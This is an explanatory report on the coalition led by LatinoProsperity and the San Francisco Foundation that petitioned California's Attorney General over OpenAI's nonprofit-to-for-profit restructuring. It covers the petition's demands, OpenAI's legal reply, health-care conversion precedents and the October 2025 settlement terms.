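# LatinoProsperity's opposition to OpenAI's for-profit conversion

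## Who is LatinoProsperity, and who joined it against OpenAI's plan?

LatinoProsperity is a nonprofit advocacy group that works to narrow the wealth gap between Latino and White households in the United States. In January 2025, LatinoProsperity and the San Francisco Foundation, a Bay Area grantmaker, began leading a coalition against the restructuring of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. OpenAI had started in 2015 as a charity and now planned to hand its business to a for-profit company in which the charity would only hold shares. The coalition, which now campaigns as EyesOnOpenAI, asked California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, to block the plan until he had secured the charity's property for the public. OpenAI changed the plan in May 2025 and completed a different reorganization that October. According to the Economic Security Project, a coalition member, the coalition was still asking Bonta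 in 2026 to revisit his agreement with OpenAI.

Much of the attention was due to the sums at stake. Investors valued OpenAI at $157 billion in October 2024, and press reports put the figure at $300 billion by February 2025. Both figures are for the whole business, including investors' claims, although the coalition's press releases used them to measure what the charity itself owned. In the autumn of 2024, Robert Weissman, co-president of the consumer group Public Citizen, gave a narrower estimate that a buyer should pay at least $30 billion just for control of OpenAI, according to The Markup's *California Is Investigating OpenAI's Conversion To a For-Profit Company*.

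### LatinoProsperity and Orson Aguilar

LatinoProsperity calls itself a national organization and lobbies at the federal, state and local levels. It usually works on research and advocacy about household wealth. For example, in a 2025 release, *New Report Finds Latino Wealth Gap in California*, it reported that Latino households in California hold 11 percent of the wealth of White households, compared with 27 percent nationally. The group attributes the gap to lower incomes, lower homeownership rates, and poor access to retirement plans and business capital.

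Orson Aguilar, the founding president and chief executive, co-wrote that report. He comes from Boyle Heights in Los Angeles and spent twenty years at the Greenlining Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for economic opportunity for people of color. He rose there from program manager to president in a little over ten years, according to the magazine Hispanic Executive, and later moved to the consumer lender Oportun. He has also run the UnidosUS Action Fund, according to Luz Media's *Orson Aguilar*, and directed economic policy work at UnidosUS, the Latino civil rights organization formerly called the National Council of La Raza. His career has been in lending, savings and income policy, and has had little to do with artificial intelligence or charity law.

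### What OpenAI was

OpenAI (2015) introduced itself as a nonprofit research company whose work would be "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return." Its backers, including Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Amazon Web Services, committed $1 billion, but OpenAI (2024) reported receiving $137 million in cash donations, plus computing credits and discounts.

The founders incorporated the charity, OpenAI, Inc., in Delaware. Its certificate of incorporation declared the charity's property "irrevocably dedicated" to its stated purposes and barred its income and assets from benefiting any private person. The coalition quoted both clauses in the San Francisco Foundation's *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), the 29-page complaint it filed with Bonta on April 9, 2025.

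Those clauses matter because everything a charity owns is legally a charitable asset, including software, patents and shares in other companies as well as money. All of it is subject to a charitable trust, which here means a legal duty rather than a separate fund with its own trustees. Whoever holds the property must use it for the charity's purpose and not for private gain. A charity can still sell its property, but it may not let the value pass to insiders or investors. If it sells a building at a fair price, for example, the money replaces the building in the trust.

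By 2019 OpenAI's leaders had concluded that donations would never pay for the computing power they wanted, and they estimated that they needed about $10 billion. OpenAI (2019) therefore announced OpenAI LP, a "capped-profit" company underneath the charity, which took over most of the staff and could sell stakes to investors. A first-round investor who put in $1 million could take out at most $100 million, and any return beyond that belonged to the nonprofit. In its first letter to Bonta, the coalition described this hundredfold limit as if it applied to investors generally, but OpenAI had set it for the first round and said that it expected lower multiples in later ones.

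The nonprofit kept control, at least formally. Its board governed the new company, only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake in it, and those directors could not vote on matters where investors' interests and the mission might conflict. In November 2023 the board dismissed Altman, by then the chief executive. Most of the employees threatened to quit unless he came back, and he did. The San Francisco Foundation and its fellow petitioners took the episode as evidence that the board could no longer exercise its formal control.

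### The plan of December 27, 2024

OpenAI then proposed to turn the capped-profit company into a Delaware public benefit corporation (PBC) with ordinary shares. It said it needed more capital than it had imagined, and that investors at that scale wanted conventional equity. The nonprofit would exchange its interest in the existing company for shares in the PBC, at a value set by independent financial advisers. OpenAI wrote that the PBC would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business," while the nonprofit would hire staff for charitable projects in health care, education and science.

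Most of the dispute was about that sentence. OpenAI presented the change as good for the charity, which would become one of the richest in history. The coalition took it to mean that the charity would lose its authority over the technology. OpenAI had not said who would choose the PBC's directors, and The Markup noted that the company stopped short of announcing a transfer of control. Still, the coalition's reading was the natural one, because OpenAI had assigned the running of the business to the PBC and given the nonprofit a different job.

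A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company. Unlike an ordinary company's directors, its directors are required by Delaware law to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in its charter. Directors of a charity don't have to balance these interests, because private profit is not among the purposes they may serve. The coalition's objection was that property the law reserved for one purpose would pass to managers who were legally required to weigh that purpose against investors' returns.

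The signatories also doubted that anyone could hold a PBC to its duty, because only shareholders can sue over it. San Francisco Foundation's *Coalition Request for Attorney General Action* (2025), the January letter, makes that claim, but the supporting footnote ends with the unfilled placeholder "CITE." The claim is still sound. In the petition, the signatories cited section 367 of the Delaware statute, which lets only stockholders bring such suits.

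### Why the coalition went to Bonta

In California, the Attorney General is mainly responsible for supervising charitable trusts. He can investigate a charity's transactions, require its officers to answer questions under oath, and go to court to protect its assets. His authority extends to charities incorporated elsewhere that do business or hold assets in the state. OpenAI is incorporated in Delaware, but it has its headquarters in California and registered there in January 2016. It ultimately did not contest his authority, and the memorandum of understanding it signed with the California Attorney General (2025) in October 2025 names the OpenAI nonprofit as one of the out-of-state charities under his supervision.

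His office was already questioning OpenAI when the coalition first wrote. On December 6, 2024, deputy attorney general Christopher Lamerdin sent OpenAI a letter asking how it planned to restructure, what its assets were worth and how it would move them out of the nonprofit. He cited the "irrevocably dedicated" clause and the office's duty to protect assets held in charitable trust, and asked for a reply by January 8. The office called the request part of an ongoing investigation.

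Others had challenged OpenAI before the coalition did. Public Citizen had been writing to the attorneys general of California and Delaware since the board crisis of 2023, Musk had sued, and Meta, a competitor of OpenAI, urged Bonta on December 12 to stop the conversion. In the petition, the coalition's members said they understood that Bonta had opened his investigation in response to concerns raised "by ourselves and others." But Lamerdin's letter went out nearly eight weeks before the coalition's first letter, which weakens the coalition's claim to credit for the investigation. *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, a later commentary by Aguilar and Bracy (2026), has a headline that conflicts with the same timeline if "intervene" includes the inquiry. The coalition added a large group of California institutions with no commercial stake in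 a rival AI company.

### How the coalition formed

Aguilar led the coalition with Fred Blackwell, chief executive of the San Francisco Foundation. It is one of the country's largest community foundations, which pool gifts from many donors and make grants in one region. The two men's names come first among the signatures on the January letter, whose opening page is misdated January 29, 2024, instead of 2025. San Francisco Foundation's *News Round-Up* on the petition calls LatinoProsperity the foundation's "coalition co-chair," and Bloomberg Law's *Block OpenAI For-Profit Conversion, California Petitioners Urge* (2025) also names the two organizations as leaders.

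According to Obsolete's *Inside OpenAI's Controversial Plan to Abandon its Nonprofit Roots*, the members organized because they feared that billions in charitable assets would pass into private hands without enough oversight. They were not campaigning against AI, and Blackwell said in KQED's *Calls Grow for OpenAI to Make Good on Its Promises*, "We are not opposed to any conversion of nonprofit to for-profit." He wanted a proper accounting of the assets and for the process to end with an independent charity.

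The coalition later took the name EyesOnOpenAI. On August 4, 2025, Encode (2025), an AI policy group, described the "newly-named EyesOnOpenAI Coalition" as one of three organizers of an open letter asking OpenAI for more transparency. The other two were The Midas Project, a watchdog on AI companies, and the people who led the writing of *Not For Private Gain*, an earlier open letter against the restructuring.

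It is not obvious why LatinoProsperity, a group devoted to Latino wealth, took a leading role in the opposition. Aguilar's public reasons were about charity in general. When the coalition published its first letter, he warned of a precedent that "could jeopardize the integrity and stability of nonprofits" (San Francisco Foundation, *Coalition Requests Attorney General Action to Protect OpenAI's Charitable Assets*, 2025). In April, he described the members' one shared goal as "ensuring OpenAI's nonprofit funds serve the public good" (San Francisco Foundation, *Calling on California Attorney General to protect OpenAI charitable assets*). He did not mention Latino households in either statement.

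OpenAI had announced a commission to advise it on its charitable work, and Aguilar told Obsolete that the announcement reminded him of the financial institutions of 2008. The comparison fits his career in lending and household wealth. One could infer that his group became involved because it studies who owns what, and the public's share of a very large fortune was still undecided. Aguilar argued the case on behalf of Californians at large.

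### The signatories

Twenty-seven organizations signed the January letter, including the two lead organizations. Twelve of them give money away, including the California Endowment, the James Irvine Foundation, the California Community Foundation, the Weingart Foundation and the Liberty Hill Foundation. Two more, the Kapor Foundation and Omidyar Network, spend fortunes their founders made in technology. The California Endowment and the California Wellness Foundation had a particular reason to care, since both exist because nonprofit health companies had to set aside charitable money when they became for-profit in the 1990s.

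Most of the other January signers were community and legal advocacy groups, such as the Asian Law Caucus, Public Advocates, California Calls and PICO California, a network of faith-based organizers. No unions signed, and only TechEquity, which Catherine Bracy founded and runs, dealt mainly with the technology industry.

The April petition had a much longer list of signatories and a different mix of organizations. The list has 62 entries, but Fair Housing Advocates of Northern California and the Kapor Foundation each appear twice, as does United Domestic Workers, which is also listed as UDW/AFSCME Local 3930. That leaves 59 organizations, counting the Kapor Center and the Kapor Foundation separately. The coalition's "more than fifty" and Bloomberg Law's "about 60" are both fair descriptions.

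| | January letter | Petition |
|---|---|---|
| Organizations | 27 | 59 |
| Foundations and other grantmakers | 12 | 10 |
| Unions and union councils | 0 | 3 |
| Community, legal, technology and other groups | 15 | 46 |

The important new signers were labor organizations. Besides United Domestic Workers, which represents home care workers, the California Teamsters Public Affairs Council and the western council of the United Food and Commercial Workers signed. Worker advocacy groups such as One Fair Wage and Working Partnerships USA also joined, as did several organizations that work with prisoners and former prisoners, including the Ella Baker Center for Human Rights, and national groups such as Color of Change and Demos. Oakland Privacy and Tech Oversight California slightly increased the number of technology groups, but no organization devoted mainly to AI safety signed either document.

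Some of the signatories had ties to Aguilar. The Greenlining Institute, his former employer, joined in April. He sat on the boards of two others, Innovate Public Schools and the East Los Angeles Community Corporation, according to his biographical note on a commentary he and Bracy wrote for the news organization CalMatters.

Twenty-three of the 27 signers of the January letter also signed the petition. The other four, Catalyst California, the Latino Community Foundation, Strategic Actions for a Just Economy and the Weingart Foundation, are not on the petition's list.

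## What did the coalition ask of the Attorney General, and how did OpenAI answer?

The coalition appealed to Bonta twice in early 2025 and asked for much more the second time. In the January letter, the San Francisco Foundation and its co-signers asked him to investigate whether OpenAI's past operations and its plans complied with the law on nonprofit assets. They also asked him to go to court to block the restructuring unless the charitable assets were protected by an independent valuation and by governance free of pressure for profit. They requested a meeting and said a formal complaint would follow.

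That complaint was the petition of April 9, a type of filing that would oblige Bonta to respond, according to Bloomberg Law. The San Francisco Foundation and the other petitioners asked for an investigation with forensic accounting, which uses financial records to trace money and property. They then asked Bonta to sue for a court order halting the restructuring until OpenAI had dealt with every concern about its assets, control and purpose. They also wanted OpenAI to account for everything the charity had received, spent, invested and developed, and they wanted the charitable assets valued at full market price. The valuation had to include the nonprofit's right to control OpenAI and come to at least $97.4 billion, the sum that Elon Musk and a group of investors had offered for the nonprofit's assets in February.

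The last and most drastic demand was to transfer all of the charitable assets to new or existing charities that were fully independent of OpenAI and had the skills and track record to pursue OpenAI's charitable purposes. In January the coalition had been open to OpenAI's nonprofit keeping its property under better governance, but by April the petitioners had concluded that the assets would not be safe there.

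It is unclear whether the new charities were supposed to take control of OpenAI or receive payment for it. The petitioners wanted "all charitable assets" transferred and included the right to control among the things to be valued, so read literally, their demand covered control too. But the San Francisco Foundation's press release of the same day described the demand as a transfer of the assets' "assessed value", which suggests money or shares. Blackwell's statement to KQED that the coalition did not oppose every conversion also fits a demand for payment.

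### The "$300 billion" slogan

The press release valued the charitable assets at "up to $300 billion," while Blackwell's quotation referred to "over $300 billion in nonprofit assets." The $300 billion figure is the valuation of all of OpenAI, including investors' stakes.

The petitioners were more careful in the petition itself. They gave OpenAI's value as $300 billion and set the minimum value of the charity's assets at less than a third of that. They also complained that the nonprofit could expect only a tiny share of future profits, which is hard to reconcile with its owning everything. They never argued that the billions of dollars investors later put into OpenAI belonged to the public, though one could defend the slogan on the ground that all of OpenAI's technology grew out of charitable property.

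### The charitable-trust argument and OpenAI's reply

OpenAI first answered in April, when a spokesman told KQED about the nonprofit, "We're not selling it, we're doubling down on its work." Its full answer, *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), came on May 15, ten days after OpenAI had announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. It is a 13-page letter to Bonta from two outside lawyers, Ann O'Leary of Jenner & Block and William Savitt of Wachtell, Lipton, Rosen & Katz. Several of their arguments depend on the May announcement, but their account of the charity's property does not.

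The petitioners had to show that California could act against a Delaware charity. Under the "internal affairs doctrine," the state that charters a corporation governs its internal rules, and the petitioners accepted that Delaware law applied to matters such as bylaws and board meetings. For OpenAI's assets, they relied on *Lidow v. Superior Court* (2012), in which a California appeals court recognized an exception where another state has a more significant relationship to the parties and the transaction. OpenAI had always been based in California and had built up its assets there. OpenAI's lawyers did not argue the jurisdiction question, writing that it was not "profitably addressed" while OpenAI was cooperating with the attorneys general of both states. This left OpenAI free to raise it later.

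The petitioners cited the "irrevocably dedicated" clause in OpenAI's charter along with *Pacific Home v. Los Angeles County* (1953), in which the California Supreme Court held that a charity could not legally divert its property to non-charitable ends. They also cited a stricter rule from *Queen of Angels Hospital v. Younger* (1977). In that case, an appeals court barred a hospital corporation from spending its assets on medical clinics, even though the clinics might have done just as much good, because the corporation's purpose was to run a hospital.

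On that basis, the petitioners criticized a change OpenAI made to its charter in 2020. The original version committed the charity to "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable," meaning to publish it for anyone to use. The new version referred only to distributing it. The petitioners acknowledged serious arguments against open-source AI, but they inferred a profit motive because the change came soon after the partnership with Microsoft began. OpenAI's lawyers did not mention the amendment.

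OpenAI's lawyers also did not concede that a charitable trust existed. They assumed one for the sake of argument ("even accepting as true") and noted that OpenAI and Musk were litigating whether his early donations had created one. They also distinguished three of the petitioners' cases, one about fraudulent telemarketers and two about charities accused of handing property to their own members. Those facts are far from OpenAI's, but the lawyers did not address *Pacific Home* or *Queen of Angels*, which were more relevant to whether OpenAI had kept to its purpose.

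*Queen of Angels* also limits what the coalition could ask for. If the court's rule applies, OpenAI's wealth has to go toward safe and beneficial AI and cannot become a general fund for health, housing or education in California. The petitioners allowed for this by requiring that recipients be able to advance OpenAI's charitable purposes. In the press release, the coalition asked only that recipients be "committed to serving the public interest." The petition would not have excluded the signatories themselves, although few had any record in AI safety.

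When OpenAI created its capped-profit company in 2019, it moved most of its staff, research and computing resources out of the charity. The petitioners argued that this transfer would have been plainly unlawful if the nonprofit's board had not controlled the new company. They drew the rule from federal tax cases about nonprofit hospitals that had gone into business with for-profit partners. Control was central to their argument because, under that rule, the transfer would become a diversion of assets once the board lost control.

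The lawyers answered that the nonprofit had been paid for what it handed over with a capped equity stake at fair market value, based on an independent valuation that its board had commissioned. They said it had also kept its residual stake, the right to profits above the caps. According to them, its charitable assets were now "principally" these two interests, and it still held both.

This is OpenAI's best argument. If the price was fair in 2019, the trust now attaches to the equity instead of the technology. But the lawyers didn't say what the valuation was or which firm produced it. The petitioners had asked Bonta to find out whether the parties had negotiated the terms at arm's length, and outsiders couldn't tell from the reply. The lawyers also didn't treat the right to control OpenAI as an asset with its own value.

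A smaller dispute was over whether OpenAI had reported the 2019 transfer to the Attorney General, as the petitioners said California law required. OpenAI's lawyers said it had, and cited an annual registration report dated November 30, 2020, more than twenty months after OpenAI announced the new company.

The petitioners cited Sam Altman's dismissal and return in November 2023 as proof that the nonprofit controlled OpenAI only on paper. The board had accused Altman of not being candid with it. The petitioners wrote that the board distrusted him because he had misled directors about OpenAI's safety processes and had not told them he personally owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, a venture fund with $175 million in commitments by May 2023. He gave up control of the fund in March 2024.

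The petitioners made at least one mistake here. They wrote that the board learned from Twitter about the full release of GPT-2, an early language model, but the article they cited is about the launch of ChatGPT, as its headline shows.

OpenAI's lawyers described the same events as a "wave of support" for Altman from nearly all employees. They said the nonprofit had emerged stronger, with five new independent directors within months, a stricter conflict-of-interest policy and a whistleblower hotline. They called it an "outrageous claim" that employees had backed Altman to protect their own financial stakes. *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General* (2025), by Garrison Lovely, the journalist who obtained the letter, quotes a former employee who had signed in support of Altman and disagreed. This person recalls that OpenAI was arranging a sale of employees' shares at the time and that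 "people had millions of dollars on the line." This is the account of one anonymous source, who also said that many colleagues signed because they feared the company would otherwise die.

OpenAI's lawyers did not explain why a board that had been unable to enforce its most important decision would be able to enforce the next one. They also did not discuss the Startup Fund or the allegations about safety processes. OpenAI's promise in May that the nonprofit would stay in control doesn't address this part of the petition, because the petitioners' complaint was that formal control had already failed.

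**Private benefit.** The petitioners also argued that OpenAI was enriching investors in breach of its federal tax exemption. By their account, Microsoft would take 75 percent of profits until it had recovered its $13 billion investment. It would then take 49 percent, and the nonprofit 2 percent, up to a cap that was apparently $92 billion. The petitioners admitted that the terms were not fully public, and they relied on financial commentary rather than the contracts. OpenAI also had no profits to divide yet, and its internal projections showed none before 2029.

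OpenAI's lawyers neither confirmed nor disputed these figures. They argued that a charity may work through a profitable company if the charity keeps control, and that OpenAI had warned its investors that the mission came before profit. They cited the Mozilla Foundation, whose for-profit subsidiary develops the Firefox browser, as a precedent. The comparison supports their point about control, but the lawyers mentioned only Mozilla's commercial partners, such as Google, and described no outside investors with a claim on most of its profits.

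OpenAI had a better argument about who should decide the tax question. Bonta's office had recently refused Musk permission to sue on the state's behalf, and had written that questions about the tax exemption were for the Internal Revenue Service. The petitioners had cited federal tax law as a guide for Bonta, so the refusal did not settle their state-law claims, but it made the tax argument a weak basis for Bonta to sue.

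### The health-care precedent

The coalition modeled its proposed remedy on the conversions of nonprofit health insurers and providers in the 1980s and 1990s. In January 1993, Blue Cross of California moved most of its managed-care business into a for-profit subsidiary, WellPoint. After the Attorney General and the state's Department of Corporations put pressure on the insurer, it committed more than $3 billion in stock and cash to a pair of independent grantmakers, the California HealthCare Foundation and the California Endowment. Health Net, another insurer, had to set up the California Wellness Foundation when it became a for-profit company. The January signatories cited a 1997 estimate that such conversions had produced more than 60 foundations with about $10 billion.

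Public Citizen (2024) had cited Blue Cross to Bonta before the coalition did, calling it "perhaps the key precedent." But the coalition could speak from experience, because its members included the California Endowment and the California Wellness Foundation. Richard Tate, who runs the California Wellness Foundation, said that it existed because earlier attorneys general had acted, and that Bonta now had "a similar opportunity."

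OpenAI's lawyers dismissed the analogy in a footnote. They wrote that the nonprofit was not converting and that the earlier cases had relied on a statute that did not apply to OpenAI. They were right about the statute, since the provision they cited covers nonprofits that operate or control a health facility. Bonta therefore did not have the automatic veto over OpenAI that the provision gives him over hospitals.

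The coalition's account of the history is more doubtful. It dated the health-care law to 1996, three years after Blue Cross moved its business to WellPoint, and described the law as the legislature's response to the conversions. If that is correct, the state probably began pressing Blue Cross under its general powers over charities, the same powers the petitioners wanted Bonta to use. AB 501, a 2025 bill, would have blocked OpenAI's conversion, but by the time of the petition its sponsor had rewritten it to cover aircraft liens instead, KQED reported.

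### Answers that depended on the new plan

The lawyers argued most forcefully about control, writing that it was "just not true" that OpenAI proposed to remove the nonprofit's control over its core work. They said the nonprofit would appoint the new PBC's directors, could dismiss them at any time, and would have to consent to any sale or change of mission. They argued that Musk's bid was irrelevant as a measure of value because control was not for sale, and they also called the bid a sham. They said the petitioners wanted the lawsuit to stop "a restructuring that is not being contemplated."

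All of this described the May 5 plan. On April 9, when the coalition filed, OpenAI's public plan was still for the PBC to "run and control" the business. Lovely also objects that OpenAI was faulting the coalition for accurately describing the proposal as it then stood. OpenAI had a somewhat better case against the word "conversion," because even under the December plan the nonprofit would have survived as a charity, and only the company beneath it would have changed its legal form.

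The new plan removed the reason for only some of the remedies. If the nonprofit keeps control, it doesn't need payment for giving it up, and a bid that included control is a poor guide to the value of its other assets. But the petitioners had based their demand for a transfer to independent charities on what OpenAI had already done, from the terms of 2019 to the events of 2023. OpenAI's lawyers rejected that demand only by calling the legal claims behind it unfounded.

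The lawyers acknowledged that the PBC's directors would have a duty to balance the mission against other interests, but did not respond to the objection that only shareholders can enforce this duty. Lovely points out that the existing company's operating agreement put the mission ahead of any obligation to make a profit, so the directors' duty would be weaker than before even if the nonprofit chose the directors. The lawyers also did not say how large a stake in the PBC the nonprofit would receive in exchange for its old interests.

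The letter's tone caused a separate dispute. The lawyers wrote that the petitioners' positions "echo those of OpenAI's competitors," and by Lovely's count they named Musk nearly twenty times. Meanwhile, OpenAI had emailed individual coalition members to propose a partnership built on "trust, transparency, and shared goals." Aguilar forwarded both messages to Lovely and complained that OpenAI was "implying that we are working with Musk." The coalition's arguments did overlap somewhat with Musk's. In January it had called the case in his lawsuit persuasive, and in April it used his bid as a price floor. But the lawyers offered no evidence that the coalition and Musk had worked together.

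### Control or money

Other critics of OpenAI wanted different things from the attorneys general. In Public Citizen's letter of December 17, 2024, *OpenAI's For-Profit Transformation Payments Must Go to New, Independent Charitable Enterprise*, Weissman argued that the nonprofit could not bargain honestly with a company whose chief executive sat on the nonprofit's board. *Not For Private Gain* (2025), an open letter by former OpenAI employees, legal scholars and AI researchers, followed in April, about a week after the petition. Both letters went to Bonta and Delaware's Attorney General, Kathy Jennings.

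| | The petition | Public Citizen | Not For Private Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The OpenAI nonprofit | Loses all its charitable assets | Dissolved | Stays, with a stronger board |
| Control of OpenAI | Not clearly stated | Passes to the for-profit, for a price | Stays with the nonprofit |
| Minimum value | $97.4 billion | $30 billion | No price is high enough |

The coalition's remedy was close to Public Citizen's and nearly the opposite of the one in the open letter Not For Private Gain. Fortune described the coalition as focused on getting fair market value for what the nonprofit gave up, an aim the letter's signatories rejected. They argued that OpenAI's purpose is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, benefits everyone. In their view, control of a leading AI company serves that purpose better than any sum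 of money could. They said a sale would be like a charity for safe nuclear technology giving up control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to fund other good causes.

Both sides relied on the rule that charitable property must serve the purpose for which the charity received it, and on the same California case, *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians & Surgeons* (1964). They differed over whether the nonprofit's control was still worth saving. If the board lost its power in 2023, leaving it formally in charge protects nothing, and moving the assets out of OpenAI's reach serves the public better. But a rich outside foundation is a poor substitute for the board's control if the board can recover its power. Not For Private Gain's signatories thought it could, provided that most directors had no financial interest in the company and the board had its own staff, budget and expertise. They also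 wanted the attorneys general to remove any director who had undermined the integrity of the decision to restructure.

OpenAI's new plan therefore met Not For Private Gain's main request, at least on paper. In an update that month, Not For Private Gain (2025) said the plan might be "a step in the right direction" and asked for more detail. Public Citizen's *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* (2025), sent in September, urged both officials to reject the plan and repeated the call to dissolve the nonprofit. The coalition had asked Bonta to separate the charitable assets from OpenAI's leadership, but OpenAI now proposed to keep them together.

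## How did the coalition respond to the October 2025 recapitalization?

The coalition praised Bonta's handling of the October 2025 recapitalization but objected to the result. In its view, the nonprofit was still not independent of the company, and nobody had properly established what the charity's assets were worth. It had been raising both problems since its first letter in January, and OpenAI's announcement in May that the nonprofit would stay in control had not settled them.

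### The summer of 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI set up a commission of current and former nonprofit leaders to advise it on its charitable work. Its members included the labor organizer Dolores Huerta and Robert Ross, a former head of the California Endowment, which had signed both of the coalition's filings. The commission held forums around California and recommended a $50 million fund for community groups, according to Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026). It also called for a clearer separation between OpenAI's charitable mission and its commercial needs, which was close to the coalition's complaint. The advice did not bind OpenAI, and the commission disbanded after its report.

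After OpenAI's May 5 announcement, Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings said she would check whether the nonprofit kept "appropriate control" under the new plan, according to Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* (2025). California Attorney General Rob Bonta met with the coalition that month, and in June the coalition sent him another letter urging him to investigate OpenAI's nonprofit structure, Nonprofit Quarterly reported.

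In a CalMatters commentary that July, *Why California's attorney general must continue the investigation into OpenAI* (2025), Aguilar and Catherine Bracy of TechEquity explained why they were not satisfied. Within weeks of promising to remain under nonprofit control, OpenAI had agreed to buy io, a start-up created by the iPhone designer Jony Ive, for nearly $6.5 billion. It had also announced a large data center in the United Arab Emirates. Aguilar and Bracy argued that such deals forced OpenAI to sell stakes in itself, and that this eroded the nonprofit's control. They also listed questions OpenAI had not answered, such as which of its entities owned the technology and what would happen when shareholders' interests conflicted with the public's.

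The coalition's questions were stronger than its argument about ownership stakes. In the final deal, the nonprofit's power to choose directors didn't come from its shares, so selling shares would reduce its portion of the money but would not necessarily reduce its control.

The commentary also clarified whether the coalition wanted control of OpenAI to move along with the assets, which the petition had left unclear. Aguilar and Bracy now asked for the transfer of all assets "unrelated to governance" to a new, independent charity. The existing nonprofit would keep its oversight of the company, under a board with "true independence." This position was more moderate than the petition's and compatible with OpenAI's promise that the nonprofit would stay in charge.

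### The subpoenas

By mid-October, OpenAI had subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticized it. It issued the subpoenas in its lawsuit with Elon Musk and suggested that the recipients had some connection to him, according to an NBC News report excerpted in San Francisco Foundation's *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025).

OpenAI subpoenaed the San Francisco Foundation, the coalition's co-leader. The Verge article *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* also names the Future of Life Institute, Ekō, Encode, the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity, and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology as recipients, but not LatinoProsperity. None of those five signed the January letter or the petition, although Encode had organized the August open letter with EyesOnOpenAI. Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that OpenAI had subpoenaed coalition "members"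 but named only the San Francisco Foundation.

OpenAI subpoenaed the groups' internal communications about organizing and funding, and any evidence of ties to Musk. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, denied that the subpoenas were meant to intimidate and said they were part of preserving evidence for the Musk case, The Decoder reported. The recipients objected to the breadth of the requests, although a company in litigation can legitimately ask whether its opponent is paying its critics. In May, OpenAI's lawyers had already hinted at a link between the coalition and Musk without offering evidence. Even Ross, who had served on OpenAI's commission, called the subpoenas "distressing."

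### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI completed the recapitalization on October 28. The California Attorney General (2025) and OpenAI had set out the terms for California in a memorandum they signed the day before. Its central provision concerns Class N, a special class of shares in the new PBC that belongs to the nonprofit. As long as the nonprofit holds these shares, its board alone appoints the PBC's directors and can remove them. The PBC needs the nonprofit's written approval to change its mission, sell the business or issue more Class N shares.

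According to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), both the nonprofit and other shareholders can remove directors. The other shareholders need a two-thirds vote and can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months.

On safety and security, the PBC's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The nonprofit board's Safety and Security Committee has a right of approval over the PBC's actions in this area and can stop the release of an AI model. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the nonprofit's board but not the PBC's, though he may observe the PBC's meetings. On other subjects, such as lobbying, the PBC's directors can weigh the mission against profit. Not For Private Gain also points out that the committee's full powers appear to be set out in a September 2024 document that OpenAI has not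 published.

OpenAI promised only one director besides Kolter who would serve on the nonprofit's board alone, and it had a year to arrange this. Everyone else could serve on both boards. The memorandum deals with the resulting conflict mainly through annual training on the duties these directors owe on each board, given by the PBC's own chief compliance officer and outside lawyers. Most of the PBC's directors must also be independent, but the PBC's board decides who qualifies.

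Bonta also gained ways to monitor OpenAI:

- Members of a nonprofit board committee must be available to meet his office twice a year, and senior PBC staff every quarter.
- The nonprofit must give him at least 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a change to the PBC's mission, a reduction of its Class N rights, or a move of either headquarters out of California.
- He can hire experts to review those transactions and charge the nonprofit for reasonable costs.

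The notice period gives Bonta time to go to court, but not a veto. Both sides agreed to settle disputes about the memorandum in San Francisco Superior Court, whereas in May OpenAI's lawyers had left the question of California's jurisdiction open. Bonta can now sue over the promises OpenAI made to him, which at least partly answers the coalition's objection that only shareholders can enforce a PBC's duties.

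### The nonprofit's stake

The memorandum does not give the size of the nonprofit's stake. OpenAI's chair, Taylor (2025), valued it at about $130 billion in *Built to benefit everyone*, and Johnson and Sumagaysay put it at about 26 percent of the company in *OpenAI Just Cut a Deal With California*. Together, these figures imply that the whole company was worth about $500 billion, as does Microsoft's 27 percent stake, worth $135 billion. That left about 47 percent, or about $235 billion, for employees and other investors.

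The nonprofit also received a warrant, which entitles it to additional shares if the PBC's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years, according to Not For Private Gain. If the number of shares stayed the same, the company would have to be worth about $5 trillion. OpenAI called the additional equity "significant" but did not disclose how many shares the nonprofit would get. Not For Private Gain also raised the concern that the deadline rewards the nonprofit for fast growth when caution might serve the public better.

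In exchange, the nonprofit gave up its right to all profits above the investors' caps. This right would have been worth little unless OpenAI became enormously profitable, but then it could have been worth far more than 26 percent of the company. OpenAI has not disclosed the details of the caps either, so outsiders can't calculate whether the nonprofit got a good deal.

Aguilar and Bracy pointed out in July 2026 that the nonprofit could sell all its ordinary shares, 26 percent of the company, and still choose the PBC's board through its Class N stock. The ordinary shares do offer some protection against the other shareholders' power to dismiss directors by a two-thirds vote. If votes follow ownership, the other shareholders have 74 percent, so holders of about nine-tenths of those shares would have to agree. Even so, the structure would have allowed roughly what Aguilar and Bracy had proposed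 the previous summer, with the money going to an independent charity and the nonprofit keeping its authority over OpenAI, but Bonta did not require it.

### How the deal compares with the petition

The coalition got little of what it had requested in April.

| Demand in the petition | October 2025 outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|
| An investigation with forensic accounting | Bonta investigated, but released no forensic accounting with the deal | Partly met |
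| A lawsuit to halt the restructuring | Bonta agreed not to object | Refused |
| A full accounting of the charity's assets | The memorandum contains none | Not met publicly |
| A full market valuation that includes the right to control OpenAI | The memorandum contains none, but the nonprofit kept formal control | Not met publicly |
| A value of at least $97.4 billion | A stake worth about $130 billion, plus the warrant | Met, on OpenAI's figures |
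| Transfer of all charitable assets to independent charities | The nonprofit kept its assets | Refused |

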